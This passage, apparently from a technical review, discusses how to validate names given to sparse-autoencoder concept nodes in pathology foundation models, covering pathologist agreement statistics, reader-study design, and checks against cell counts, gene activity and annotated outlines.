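The same counts show that the readers in the 2021 test had learned a looser rule than direct contact between tumour and fat, perhaps "tumour near plenty of fat". None of the 100 patches from outside the cluster met the SARIFA definition, so a reader who looked only for direct contact would have classified all of those correctly, along with 63 of the TAF patches, and scored 81.5%. The lowest-scoring reader classified 174 patches correctly (87.0%), and so must have accepted at least 11 TAF patches without direct contact. The test could not show exactly which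 rule the readers used, because it included no patches from outside the cluster in which tumour touched fat.

The difference may matter for patients. Reitsam and colleagues reviewed 138 bowel cancers without direct contact and found TAF in 45 of them. Survival did not differ significantly between patients with and without TAF, which suggests that direct contact accounts for much of the risk. But with so few patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

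It is also unclear why the survival model gave the patches in cluster 72 high scores. The clusters came from a different network, so even a perfect description of the cluster would not explain the scores. They could reflect the poorly differentiated tumour cells or something else that tends to occur near fat. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, which found a similar cluster of fat and inflammatory cells, cautions that there may be no precise definition that fits every patch in such a cluster.

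More recent work has focused on the human definition. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA) predicts adverse outcome*, combined seven groups of patients, totalling 5,932 people. Patients with direct tumour–adipocyte contact had a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (95% interval 1.55 to 2.01). All the studies were retrospective. The reported kappas, from 0.77 to 0.917, were higher than the 0.69 for widespread TAF, probably in part because "touching" is easier to judge than "near". The team proposes replacing "SARIFA" with "tumour–adipocyte contact", which describes what a pathologist should look for.

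Some evidence also links direct contact to the predictions of survival models. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, which covers more than 4,000 patients, found that tumours with direct contact were more common in the group that deep learning rated as high-risk. But poorly differentiated tumours and tumours with more budding were also more common in that group, so the association does not show which of these features the risk scores depend on. The stricter definition may be more useful in the clinic, but it fits only about two-thirds of the TAF patches, so it describes the original cluster less well.

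In a similar test for a concept node, new readers would separate patches on which the node is active from those on which it is inactive, including near misses. Each reader in the 2021 study viewed 300 patches, which would take an hour at twelve seconds each, thirty times the two minutes assumed for writing a label. Two readers would need 20,000 hours in total to test PICASSO's 10,000 more-active nodes, so researchers would have to reserve the test for the few coined labels that support an important claim.

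## Whether pathologists agree with one another

When two pathologists give the same panel different names, nobody can rely on either name without finding out why they differ. Researchers can look for these disagreements by having several pathologists judge the same panels separately. Simply counting how often their answers match can greatly overstate their agreement.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

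Percentage agreement is the share of panels on which two raters give the same answer. Some of these matches happen by chance. Two raters who each accept 90% of panels at random would both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so they would agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

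To get $p_e$, one multiplies the two raters' rates of giving each answer and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often.

Suppose two pathologists judge 100 panels. Each calls 90 of them monosemantic, and they agree on 84.

| | Second pathologist: monosemantic | Second pathologist: not monosemantic |
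|---|---|---|
| First pathologist: monosemantic | 82 | 8 |
| First pathologist: not monosemantic | 8 | 2 |

Here $p_o$ is 0.84 and $p_e$ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. Nearly all the agreement comes from panels that both pathologists accepted. Each rejected ten panels, but only two panels were rejected by both, and chance alone would produce one such panel. If each had accepted 50 panels and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68.

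Kappa also depends on the share of panels that are truly monosemantic. Two pathologists who each judge 95% of panels correctly, and make their mistakes independently, agree on 90.5% of panels whatever that share is. Their kappa is 0.81 if half of the panels are monosemantic but only 0.45 if 95% are. This makes kappas hard to compare between studies with different shares, so it helps if a study publishes the whole table. Small studies also give imprecise kappas. In the example with 84 matches and a kappa of 0.11, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.5.

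Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. For each panel, it takes the share of pairs of raters who agree (if two of three raters say yes, one pair in three agrees). It then averages these shares and corrects the average for chance agreement, using the overall frequency of each answer. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but allows for missing answers. By convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial".

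### What Histoscope measured

For *Histoscope*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, Hossain, Bell and colleagues asked two pathologists whether the learned concepts were coherent. The team trained a TopK sparse autoencoder on embeddings of colorectal tissue from the foundation model UNI. Each patch activates 250 of the dictionary's 49,152 nodes, according to mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*, the page for the released model, whereas PICASSO allows 30 to be active.

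The tool automatically labels nodes as monosemantic or polysemantic, and the team compared these labels with the blinded pathologists' judgements. The pathologists confirmed all 50 of the tool's monosemantic labels, but they also judged 32 of the 38 nodes it had labelled polysemantic to be monosemantic. If the tool is treated as one rater and the pathologists together as another, they agree on 56 of 88 nodes (64%), and kappa is only 0.18.

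The tool and the pathologists assessed different properties of the nodes, so the low kappa doesn't show that either was wrong. The tool measures how selective a node is for one diagnostic class. It ranks the patches by the node's activation and calculates how well the ranking separates each class from the others. A node for mucus would score poorly if mucus occurred in several classes, even if every patch in its panel showed mucus. The pathologists judged whether the patches had a recognisable pattern in common. Most of the 32 nodes captured a pattern that occurs in several diagnostic classes, so the tool's label "polysemantic" often meant only that a node wasn't specific to one diagnosis.

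The opposite mistake is also possible, because a node can be selective for a class without being monosemantic. For example, a class of high-grade tumours might include both solid sheets of cells and dead tissue, and a node might respond to both. The pathologists found no such case among the 50 nodes. If those were a random sample of class-selective nodes, up to 6% of such nodes could still be mixed. They probably weren't random, since the tool ranks nodes by selectivity, and the 88 nodes are only about 0.2% of the dictionary.

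The two groups add up to 82 monosemantic nodes out of 88, or 93%, but the abstract gives an overall figure of 82%. Both would be correct if the study had 100 panels and the pathologists accepted none of the other 12. If those 12 were deliberate controls, the pathologists would have accepted 93% of the real panels and rejected every control, a stronger result than 82% suggests. If they were ordinary nodes that the tool left unclassified, 82% would be the right figure to quote. The 82% might also be a share of individual judgements, counted before the team combined the two pathologists' answers.

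The abstract mentions neither control panels nor a kappa between the two pathologists, and an acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of agreement. If each pathologist accepted 82 of 100 panels, kappa could be anywhere from −0.22, if they rejected none of the same panels, to 1, if they rejected the same 18. Other researchers can't calculate kappa from the release because mnhcorp did not include the pathologists' responses with the model. ProtoMIL's 75% and 86% are even weaker evidence of agreement because they come from a single pathologist.

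### Real patches, synthetic images and finer categories

*Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reported agreement between pathologists. Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, independently classified images in random order without seeing the reference labels. For each image, they chose one class from a list or marked the image as uncertain. One task had nine kinds of colorectal tissue, such as fat, mucus and smooth muscle, and another had 11 kinds of cancer.

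Some of the images were real patches and others synthetic. To make a class visualisation, the team started from random noise and repeatedly changed the image to raise a classifier's score for one class. To make an activation atlas, they took UNI's internal numbers for many real patches and arranged them on a map, with similar patches close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the numbers in each square, and generated an image that reproduced the average. Like a concept node, an atlas square stands for a group of patches that the model represents similarly and that a pathologist has to identify.

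Pathologists agreed only moderately on the colorectal atlas (Fleiss' kappa 0.58, Krippendorff's alpha 0.56), although most of the nine tissues look quite different in real patches. Stroma and smooth muscle, which are both pink and contain long, thin cells, caused particular trouble in the class visualisations.

Real patches scored higher than class visualisations in all 42 comparisons, which covered seven measures of accuracy and agreement, three tasks and two ways of treating uncertain answers. The results overlap a lot because they come from the same pathologists and many of the same images, but the direction is clear. The published text doesn't give the individual kappas, but the March 2026 preprint, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, gives a Fleiss' kappa for colorectal tissue of 0.75 with real patches and 0.31 with class visualisations.

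This is a reason for caution about names based on generated images, such as PICASSO's perturbation series. The problem is probably less serious for PICASSO, though, because Emb2Img learned from millions of real patches and its series begin with the embedding of a real patch, whereas class visualisations start from noise and have unnatural colours.

In the cancer task, agreement on the atlases was generally higher after the team merged the adenocarcinomas (gland-forming cancers) of different organs into one category. Merging categories can never lower percentage agreement, because answers that already matched still match. But it can lower kappa, because it also raises chance agreement, so the higher kappas were not an automatic result of merging.

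The 0.82 for coarse groups and 0.11 for subclasses come from the preprint. In the published version, Gustav and colleagues added a warning that a subclass kappa is based on fewer than half of the atlas squares, because they excluded squares with uncertain answers. The excluded squares were presumably the hardest, so agreement over the whole atlas may have been even lower. Some subclasses may also be impossible to tell apart by eye. The list has separate entries for adenocarcinomas of the colon and of the rectum, which are neighbouring parts of the same organ and produce very similar tumours. Pathologists who disagree about which of the two a patch shows may still see the same features in it.

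### How much pathologists disagree about standard terms

Pathologists disagree about standard terms even on ordinary tissue, and some of that disagreement carries over into any study of node names. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement about standard terms on an unusually large scale. Three pathologists independently outlined the structures in each of 1,015 small cores of prostate tissue, using a fixed list of terms that a panel of nine participants had reviewed and adapted. In all, 47 pathologists did this work, in 14 groups of three readers.

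The list had three levels. The top level contained Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5. Each pattern had several "explanations", such as "poorly formed glands", and these had more detailed sub-explanations.

| Level | Fleiss' kappa within the groups, by term | Tissue area where at least two of three readers agreed | Tissue area where all three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleason pattern | 0.23 to 1.00 | 97.5% | 61.3% |
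| Explanation | −0.05 to 0.86 | 86.4% | 45.4% |
| Sub-explanation | −0.22 to 0.85 | 67.8% | 30.0% |

The kappas measure whether readers agreed that a structure was present anywhere in a core, while the other columns measure whether they agreed on where it was. Readers found it harder to agree on location. For example, two pathologists can both see cribriform glands in a core but outline different ones.

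Even the agreement figures for Gleason patterns may be too high. Mittmann and colleagues gave the readers each core's existing Gleason score as guidance. The readers were free to disagree with it, but seeing the same score probably made them agree with one another more often. The same would happen in a study of concept nodes if every reader saw a draft name before judging the panel.

Agreement varied greatly from one explanation to another. The mean kappa was 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands, but only 0.18 for compressed glands and 0.15 for single tumour cells. For comedonecrosis, it ranged from −0.05 in one group to 0.85 in another. Agreement on some terms evidently depends a lot on who the readers are, and a study with two pathologists can't show whether another pair would have agreed as well.

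Some of the lowest kappa values are low because readers rarely used the term. Suppose three readers examine 70 cores, and one of them marks a term on three cores while the other two never use it. About 97% of all pairs of answers match, yet Fleiss' kappa is −0.01. The supplement to the 2024 preprint *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* contains many values like this. One sub-explanation for pattern 3 had a kappa below 0.2 in 13 of the 14 groups and 0.39 in the other. Several other sub-explanations had no kappa in some groups. Values close to zero mean that the readers did not reproduce each other's rare findings, but these values are very imprecise because there are so few findings.

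Zafeiriou and colleagues used these annotations to name their nodes, but disagreement among the readers limited which names they could use. They left out compressed glands, glomeruloid glands and single cells because there were too few places where at least two readers had marked them.

Pathologists could still agree more on a concept node's name than on when the term applies. They often disagree about comedonecrosis in ordinary cores, for example, but three of them might all give that name to a panel because it shows ten strong examples side by side. They would disagree again when they applied the name to new patches, especially those on which the node was only moderately active. A study should therefore measure agreement on the panel and agreement on new patches separately.

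### Bad nodes, vague terms and difficult tissue

Low agreement on a node's name can have several causes, which call for different remedies.

The node may be mixed, meaning that it responds to more than one pattern. If six patches in a panel show mucus and four show loose stroma, one pathologist may write "mucus", another "stroma" and a third "pale areas". All three would give the same answers if they labelled the ten patches one at a time. Labelling patches individually is an easy way to detect a mixed node, and it shows roughly how the node's strongest responses divide between the patterns.

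The wording may also cause disagreement. In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) gave three pathologists the same 20 patches from each of 20 cases and asked them to choose the five most significant concepts from a list. Any two pathologists shared 60% to 65% of their choices on breast cancer in lymph nodes and 48% to 50% on prostate tissue.

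These numbers also need a correction for chance. The lymph node list had 13 concepts, so two people who each picked five at random would share 38% of their picks on average. With the 14 concepts for prostate tissue, they would share 36%. After the same correction that kappa uses, the pathologists' overlap is 0.35 to 0.43 for lymph nodes and about 0.2 for the prostate.

But the lymph node list included both "enlarged nuclei" and "large nuclei", as well as both "tumor cells" and "nuclear pleomorphism", which is a typical feature of tumour cells. Two pathologists could notice the same big, irregular nuclei and choose different terms. They could also agree about what was present but disagree about which five features mattered most. Researchers can merge near-synonyms and recalculate kappa to find out how much of the disagreement comes from wording. If kappa rises sharply, the list needs revising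 and the pathologists may be seeing much the same thing.

A precise definition can have a similar effect, as the higher kappas for direct tumour–adipocyte contact than for the tumour adipose feature suggest.

Finally, the tissue itself may be difficult. In *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), a dataset of pathologists' eye movements and diagnoses, ten readers decided whether lymph nodes contained breast cancer. They agreed in 75.7% of paired comparisons, with a mean kappa of 0.555. Kappa was 0.770 when the cancerous slides had large metastases, but only 0.382 when they had just micrometastases, which are at most two millimetres across. In another part of the study, nine pathologists made errors in 67 of 132 judgements of slides with micrometastases. Vague terms can't explain these results, because the question was clear and the same for every slide. The readers had to search whole slides, so the exact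 values wouldn't carry over to small patches, where the finding is already in view. Patches have their own difficulties, such as blur or a gland that continues beyond the edge.

The next table shows the results expected if only one of these causes were at work. In the intruder test in the second column, readers try to find a patch that does not belong in the panel.

| Cause of disagreement | Can readers spot an intruder patch? | Do they agree when labelling single patches? | Does a written definition help? |
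|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed node | Seldom | Yes | No |
| Vague term | Usually | Only if they use the same words | Yes |
| Difficult tissue | Sometimes | No | A little |

Real nodes can have all three problems at once. Showing some panels to the same pathologist twice, a few weeks apart, would add evidence. A pathologist with a personal but stable definition should give the same answer both times, whereas difficult tissue should make even the same person's answers vary.

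### How to run a reader study

Readers should work separately, and researchers should calculate agreement before the readers discuss anything. Claudio Quiros and colleagues had three pathologists do this for their clusters of lung cancer patches. Each pathologist filled in a structured form with the most common and second most common features, the amount of immune cells and necrosis, and free comments. The researchers then scored each cluster from 1 to 3 by the number of pathologists who agreed on its most common feature. These scores show which clusters are in dispute, which a single kappa for the whole study would hide. They should be compared with chance, because if three readers guessed at random among the six growth patterns that the study lists for lung adenocarcinoma, at least two would agree 44% of the time.

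Blinding should cover anything that could suggest an answer, including the model's prediction, the diagnosis of the slides and the other readers' labels. The pathologists in Gustav's study saw none of the reference labels. The pathologists who chose concepts for Sun and Tessier's team saw the model's diagnosis for each case, which could have pushed them towards the same "tumour" features and raised their agreement. Readers from outside the project are also preferable because they have no stake in the result.

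*Computational Mapping of Reactive Stroma in Prostate Cancer Yields Interpretable, Prognostic Biomarkers* (2026) used a design that researchers could adapt for concept nodes. Four board-certified pathologists independently viewed 100 patches of stroma, 50 with the altered stroma that the model detects and 50 without. They labeled each patch "normal" or "abnormal", stated their confidence and noted the visual cues they had used. The even split avoids lopsided ratings. The notes could show whether two pathologists gave the same answer for the same reason, and the confidence ratings would separate guesses from firm disagreements.

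For concept nodes, the equivalent of the 50 unaffected patches is control panels of random patches, like the random sets in the BERT experiment. Pathologists may find a pattern in more of these panels than the 14% seen in that experiment, because ten random patches from a collection of tumours may all be correctly named "tumour". Researchers could also build panels that are certain to be mixed by taking five patches from each of two unrelated nodes.

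Controls allow a simple correction. If pathologists accept a share $a$ of the real panels and a share $f$ of the controls, and if they accept every panel that is truly coherent, then the share of truly coherent panels is

$$t = \frac{a - f}{1 - f}$$

In *Histoscope*, $a$ is 82%, so the corrected share would be 79% if pathologists accepted 14% of controls and 64% if they accepted half.

Researchers should leave out the control panels when they calculate kappa for the real ones. In the earlier example, two pathologists agreed on 84 of 100 panels and had a kappa of 0.11. Adding 80 control panels that both of them rejected would raise kappa to 0.82, even though their judgements of the real panels would not change.

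An intruder test measures how coherent a concept is, and participants don't have to name it. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023), which was not a pathology study, 30 participants answered ten questions. Each question showed four image segments from one concept and one from another, and participants picked the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The participants agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on every question. In a separate task, they all named the concepts correctly.

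The closest pathology example is *Self-supervised learning reveals clinically relevant histomorphological patterns for therapeutic strategies*, a colon cancer study that sorted patches into 47 clusters. Three experts independently assessed 32 random patches from each cluster. They agreed that patches within a cluster generally looked alike and that the clusters differed from one another, some more than others. One expert then took a blinded test with groups of five patches, meant to show whether a person could recognise the patterns the clusters captured. Because only one person took the test, it is unclear whether others would do as well.

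The difficulty of the test depends largely on the choice of intruder. A patch from another organ or with a different stain would stand out even if the other four had nothing of interest in common. A better intruder comes from the same organ and hospital, and ideally from a node with a similar name. If pathologists can't tell a patch from one "glandular tumor" node apart from four patches from another, the two nodes may still differ, but not in a way pathologists can see from the panels.

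Intruder tests don't measure whether a node's name is good. To test the names, one group of pathologists can name the nodes and a second group can match the names to panels. Each question would show one name and four panels, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Nobody would have to decide whether "Tumor with fibrosis" and "Tumor w/ fibrous stroma" count as the same answer, because the second group only has to find the right panel. Some of the wrong panels should again come from similar nodes, since almost anyone could match "blue ink" to the right panel if the others showed tissue.

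PICASSO, ProtoMIL and CytoSAE report no such test. The nearest precedent is the Monza study of the tumour adipose feature. Matching panels would take much less time than grading whole cases under a microscope. At one minute per question, a pathologist could test 100 names in under two hours.

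## Testing labels against independent measurements

Several pathologists can agree on a name because they all looked at the same unrepresentative panel of patches. To find out whether the name holds elsewhere, researchers can treat it as a prediction. If a node means "plasma cells", its activation should be higher on patches with more plasma cells (immune cells that produce antibodies), including patches nobody saw during naming. Testing this requires another way to find plasma cells, such as a cell-counting program, gene activity or outlines drawn by pathologists.

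### Precision and recall of a label

A node may be active on patches that don't fit its label, or inactive on patches that do. Precision and recall measure these two kinds of error:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active patches that fit the label}}{\text{all active patches}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{active patches that fit the label}}{\text{all patches that fit the label}}$$

Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 patches contain plasma cells, and a node is active on 1,000 patches, 950 of which contain them. The label "plasma cells" then has a precision of 95% but a recall of only 19%, because the node is inactive on the other 4,050 patches with plasma cells. A panel of the patches that activate the node most strongly would fit the label perfectly, and even ten active patches chosen at random would all fit it about 60% of the time.

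Low recall often means that the label is too broad. The next table gives the same node two narrower labels, with invented counts.

| Label | Patches that fit | Active patches that fit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma cells | 5,000 | 950 | 95% | 19% | 0.32 |
| Clusters of plasma cells | 1,100 | 900 | 90% | 82% | 0.86 |
| Clusters of plasma cells beside a gland | 200 | 190 | 19% | 95% | 0.32 |

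The middle label is the best. The other two have the same F1, so a study that reported only F1 would not show whether to narrow or broaden a poor label.

Low recall can also mean that several nodes each respond to only some examples of the same concept. If four other nodes are active on most of the remaining plasma cells, "plasma cells" is a good name for the five nodes together, and each node needs a more specific name.

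Precision and recall both depend on the threshold above which a node counts as active. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. *Histoscope* avoids choosing a threshold by ranking nodes by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), calculated for each diagnostic class.

Recall is harder to measure because someone has to look for plasma cells in patches where the node is inactive. In the example, only about 4% of these patches contain any, so a pathologist would have to view around 1,200 to find 50 missed patches. At twelve seconds each, this would take four hours. Researchers therefore prefer measurements that already cover every patch.

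### Plasma-cell counts from another model

In 2024, Le and colleagues at the company PathAI made an early comparison of this kind by correlating each node's activation with counts of several cell types in each patch. One node had a correlation of 0.7 with plasma-cell counts, while the best single number in the raw embedding reached only 0.29. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in the counts that each accounted for, which was 49% for the node and about 8% for the raw number.

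The raw embedding was at a disadvantage because it had only 384 numbers to choose from, while the sparse autoencoder had 3,072 nodes. The extra candidates probably do not explain the whole gap, but a fairer comparison would also let a simple model combine all 384 numbers. That would show how much information about plasma cells the embedding contains, even if no single number captures it.

Plasma cells were also the most favourable case. For the other cell types, the best nodes had correlations from 0.21 to 0.63, and a correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. A label based on the panel for the node at 0.21 could still correctly describe the patches that activate it most strongly, but the activation would be nearly useless for counting cells.

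A high correlation with plasma cells does not rule out a similar one with lymphocytes, so the team also measured how specific the features were. Their score is the entropy of a feature's association with five cell types. If $p_i$ is the share that belongs to cell type $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \log_{10} p_i$$

The score is 0 if one cell type accounts for the whole association and 0.70 if all five have equal shares. Le and colleagues report 0.42 for the sparse side of the comparison and 0.65 for the raw side. For example, shares of 0.70, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02 give a score of 0.42, and shares of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 give 0.65. A score of 0.42 is therefore consistent with one dominant cell type plus some response to others, whereas a pure plasma-cell detector would score 0.

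Entropy is calculated from shares, which do not reflect how strong the correlations are, so a node with weak correlations can score as well as one with strong correlations. The score also covers only the five cell types, so a node that responds to both plasma cells and blue ink could look highly specific.

The main weakness is that the counts came from another model, PathAI's own PathExplore. If its errors are unrelated to the node's, they make the node look worse than it is. For example, if PathExplore's counts had a correlation of 0.8 with the true counts, an observed correlation of 0.7 would imply a correlation of about 0.88 between the node and the true counts. But both models use images of the same stained tissue. If both misclassify small tumour cells with off-centre nuclei as plasma cells, the correlation will rise even if no plasma cells are present. Le and colleagues repeated the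 analysis on slides from another public collection, CPTAC, which makes a peculiarity of the original slides a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out an error that PathExplore makes on all slides. Having pathologists count the cells in a few hundred patches would help to show whether shared errors inflate the correlation.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* (2025), has a more cautious title. It still describes the features as monosemantic, but says that complete monosemanticity will take more work. It also reports that a model trained on everyday photographs lacked these biological representations.

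### PICASSO's search for lymphocyte nodes

Kim and colleagues used a detector's output to find nodes instead of testing names they already had. In their lymphocyte search, the detector had marked 97,754 of the 100,000 patches as positive and the rest as negative, so a classifier that called every patch positive would be right 97.8% of the time. The team sensibly scored classifiers by AUROC (also called AUC), which does not reward this, and kept only those that scored above 0.9 on validation patches.

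The few negatives matter because they determine what the classifier had to distinguish. If most of them showed fat or muscle, a node that responded to any crowded tissue could have separated the two groups. Negatives full of small, dark tumour cells would have been a much better test of the label "lymphocytes". The team did check the selected nodes by raising their values and looking at the generated images, which should have exposed a node that responded to crowded tumour cells.

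Kim and colleagues chose the classifier that used the fewest nodes, which keeps the list short but is a poor way to measure recall. The preprint also gives two sizes for the final list, ten nodes and five, so the correct number is unclear. Perhaps ten passed the visual check and the team used the best five in the simulated treatment. Without a definite list, other researchers can't calculate what share of lymphocyte patches the nodes cover.

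### Comparing activations with genes

Gene activity is a more independent measurement because it does not come from the stained image. Spatial transcriptomics measures the number of RNA copies of each gene at many small spots on a tissue section. Researchers align the spots with an H&E image of the same tissue and correlate a node's activation with each gene's activity.

Kim and colleagues tested the "Neoplastic epithelial cell" node on 18,582 spots from the lymph nodes of four patients with metastatic breast cancer. The strongest correlation was with *PIGR* (r = 0.49), a gene whose protein carries antibodies across epithelium. This fits the label well, because healthy lymph nodes contain hardly any epithelial cells and those in a metastasis are tumour cells.

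The correlation is less certain than 18,000 spots would suggest, because the spots come from only four patients. Suppose two patients contribute equal numbers of spots, and one patient's averages for both activation and gene activity are two within-patient standard deviations higher than the other's, perhaps because of a darker stain and an unusual tumour. The pooled correlation will be 0.5 even if the two measurements are unrelated within each patient. Kim and colleagues partly address this by showing that activation and *PIGR* occur in the same regions of a tissue section. Separate correlations for each patient would be stronger evidence.

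A single gene rarely identifies a cell type, so the team also compared the correlated genes with published gene sets. The matches for this node included epithelial cells, but also mucous cells of the salivary gland, which would not be expected in a lymph node. Different epithelial cells use many of the same genes, so the gene evidence supports the label "epithelial", while "neoplastic" depends on where the tissue came from and what the cells look like.

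Gene activity reveals much less about architecture. If someone could rearrange a patch's tumour cells from a cribriform gland into a solid sheet, the RNA counts would stay the same, but a pathologist would name the patch differently. Real cribriform and solid tumours may differ in gene activity, but a correlation with an epithelial gene like *PIGR* isn't enough to distinguish them.

PICASSO's "Hobnailing" node is difficult to check against gene activity. In 7,505 spots from two patients with lung adenocarcinoma, the node was most strongly associated with immune-related genes, including *CXCR4* (r = 0.45), and the matching gene sets included T-cell activation. These associations are not evidence of hobnailing, in which cells bulge into the lumen. They suggest that the node also responds to immune cells around the glands, which would fit the extra stroma in its perturbation series. The node's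 correlation with *EGFR* was 0.29, but this also measures gene activity rather than cell shape.

### A benchmark based on marker genes

In *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of comparison into a standard test called BioScore. They defined 52 "cell identities", each by a set of marker genes that earlier studies had linked to it. For example, *MZB1*, *JCHAIN* and *SDC1* mark plasma cells. They mapped each identity across 27 tissue sections from 13 organs, using 112,056 patches with measured gene activity.

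The team trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of 11 image models and sorted its nodes into 3,000 groups, so that models with larger dictionaries would not have more chances to find a match. For each cell identity, they selected the group with the highest value of

$$Q = \rho - 3U$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the group's activation and the identity's map, and $U$ is a penalty for correlating with other identities more than their overlap with this one would predict. Suppose the maps of plasma cells and B cells have a correlation of 0.5. A group with a correlation of 0.7 with the plasma cell map should then have a correlation of about 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 with the B cell map, just because the two cell types occur together. If the actual correlation is 0.45, the excess is 0.10. $U$ is the root mean square of these excesses over all the other identities, with negative ones counted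 as zero. If there are four other identities and only B cells have an excess, $U$ is 0.05 and $Q$ is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55.

The 52 identities matched 46 to 51 different groups with the penalty but only 34 to 43 without it, because some groups were then the best match for several cell types. A study that names nodes by their highest correlation could easily give several precise names to one node for "immune cells in general".

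All eight pathology models scored higher (0.299 to 0.371) than the three models trained on everyday images (0.214 to 0.232). The lower scores are a baseline for how well a model with no training on tissue can do when a program picks the best of 3,000 groups. Vilars and colleagues also trained supervised probes, which can use the whole embedding to predict each identity. The probes ranked the models similarly, but a good probe shows only that the embedding contains the information. BioScore also requires that information to be concentrated in one group of nodes.

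The benchmark ranks image models and does not check the names pathologists have given to single nodes. Researchers could use the same formula to check those names, but only for some labels. Thirty-one of the 52 identities are immune cells, and fibroblasts and liver cells are missing because the gene panels left out their main markers. The formula also could not check a label such as "tissue fold", which has no marker gene.

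Marker genes can also mislead. On these sections, a published set for mesothelial cells, which line body cavities, matched the location of ovarian cancer instead, and the team dropped it. A board-certified pathologist then compared the gene maps with the H&E images to check that each identity appeared in plausible places, so even this reference depends partly on a pathologist's judgment.

Muench, Thielmann and colleagues (2026) start with a model that predicts gene activity from H&E images and trace its predictions back to sparse-autoencoder concepts. This can suggest which visual patterns go with a gene, but it is not an independent check on a concept's label when the gene activity is itself predicted from the image.

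### Training nodes to match pathologists' outlines

Names that describe tissue architecture need to be checked against a reference that records shape, such as the outlines Zafeiriou and colleagues used. They trained their nodes to match these outlines, so they had to test the names on tissue left out of training.

During this training, the activations had to predict what fraction of three readers had marked each structure in each square of tissue 32 micrometres wide. If two of the three readers called a square cribriform, its target for that structure was two-thirds, so the training accounted for their frequent disagreements. The nodes still had to reconstruct the embeddings, which kept them from simply copying the outlines.

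To test each name, the team added up the activations of all nodes with that name and used AUROC to measure how well the total separated squares with the structure from squares without it. A square counted as having the structure if at least two readers had marked it. No reader who outlined a test core had contributed to the training for that core.

| Structure | AUROC on test cores | Range over seven training runs | Nodes that fit this name best |
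|---|---|---|---|
| Cords of tumour cells | 0.949 | 0.947 to 0.950 | 14 of 15 |
| Solid groups of tumour cells | 0.943 | 0.938 to 0.946 | 3 of 12 |
| Well-formed glands | 0.921 | 0.919 to 0.924 | 16 of 16 |
| Cribriform glands | 0.899 | 0.898 to 0.900 | 20 of 24 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 0.759 | 0.759 to 0.763 | 10 of 17 |
| Comedonecrosis | 0.719 | 0.719 to 0.860 | 1 of 5 |

The last column comes from a check on single nodes. For each node, the team calculated how much more often readers had marked each structure where the node was active than they had on average. The name with the largest increase is the node's best fit. Each node has only one best fit, so the column counts no node twice. The column adds up to 64, so 64 of the 69 named nodes fit one of their own names best.

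A set of nodes can still score well under a name that doesn't fit most of them. The solid-group nodes reach an AUROC of 0.943, but "solid groups" is the best fit for only three of the twelve. Readers often marked cords and solid groups in the same places, so nodes that follow cords can also find solid groups. The last column is therefore a better guide than the AUROC for naming a single node.

The most demanding test of the cribriform name used biopsies from another hospital, whose cribriform labels were not used in training. The AUROC was 0.849 over 2,122 patches, with a wide 95% interval (0.723 to 0.984) because the patches came from only 21 patients. Some of this success comes from telling cancer apart from other tissue. Among patches showing Gleason pattern 4, where the task was to separate cribriform glands from other pattern 4 growth, the AUROC was 0.789 (0.629 to 0.963).

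An ordinary network trained on the full embeddings with the same outlines reached 0.822 and 0.746 in the two tests. The intervals overlap too much to call the named nodes better, but using them seems to sacrifice little accuracy.

Naming by alignment has three advantages. Each name refers to something pathologists drew, nobody has to interpret thousands of panels, and the names still apply after retraining. Three of the seven runs began with independently trained dictionaries, and five of the six maps hardly changed.

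The trade-off is that the method cannot discover patterns that are not on the list. A match also shows less than it would for an ordinary node. The embedding must contain enough information to recognise cribriform glands, for example, but some nodes may separate them from other tissue because of the readers' labels. Measuring how well the best nodes matched the outlines before alignment would show how much alignment changed the match. Researchers can also remove the aligned nodes and see whether the predicted grade changes.

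### Comparing explanations with the literature

The tests so far concern single nodes or small sets. Lazard and colleagues tested whether the names that best explain a classifier together describe a disease correctly. Their benchmark, MorphoRecoveryBench, has seven classification tasks in six organs, such as telling lobular from ductal breast cancer. The team compiled reference descriptions for 11 of the classes from published sources, including World Health Organization guidelines where possible, and a board-certified pathologist removed vague or generic features.

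SCOPE rebuilds a slide's embedding from a few of 989 named terms and calculates how much each term contributes to the prediction. A language model turns the most important terms into one to three sentences, then compares those sentences with the reference. In this test, precision is the share of claims in the generated text that match the reference, and recall is the share of reference features that the text includes.

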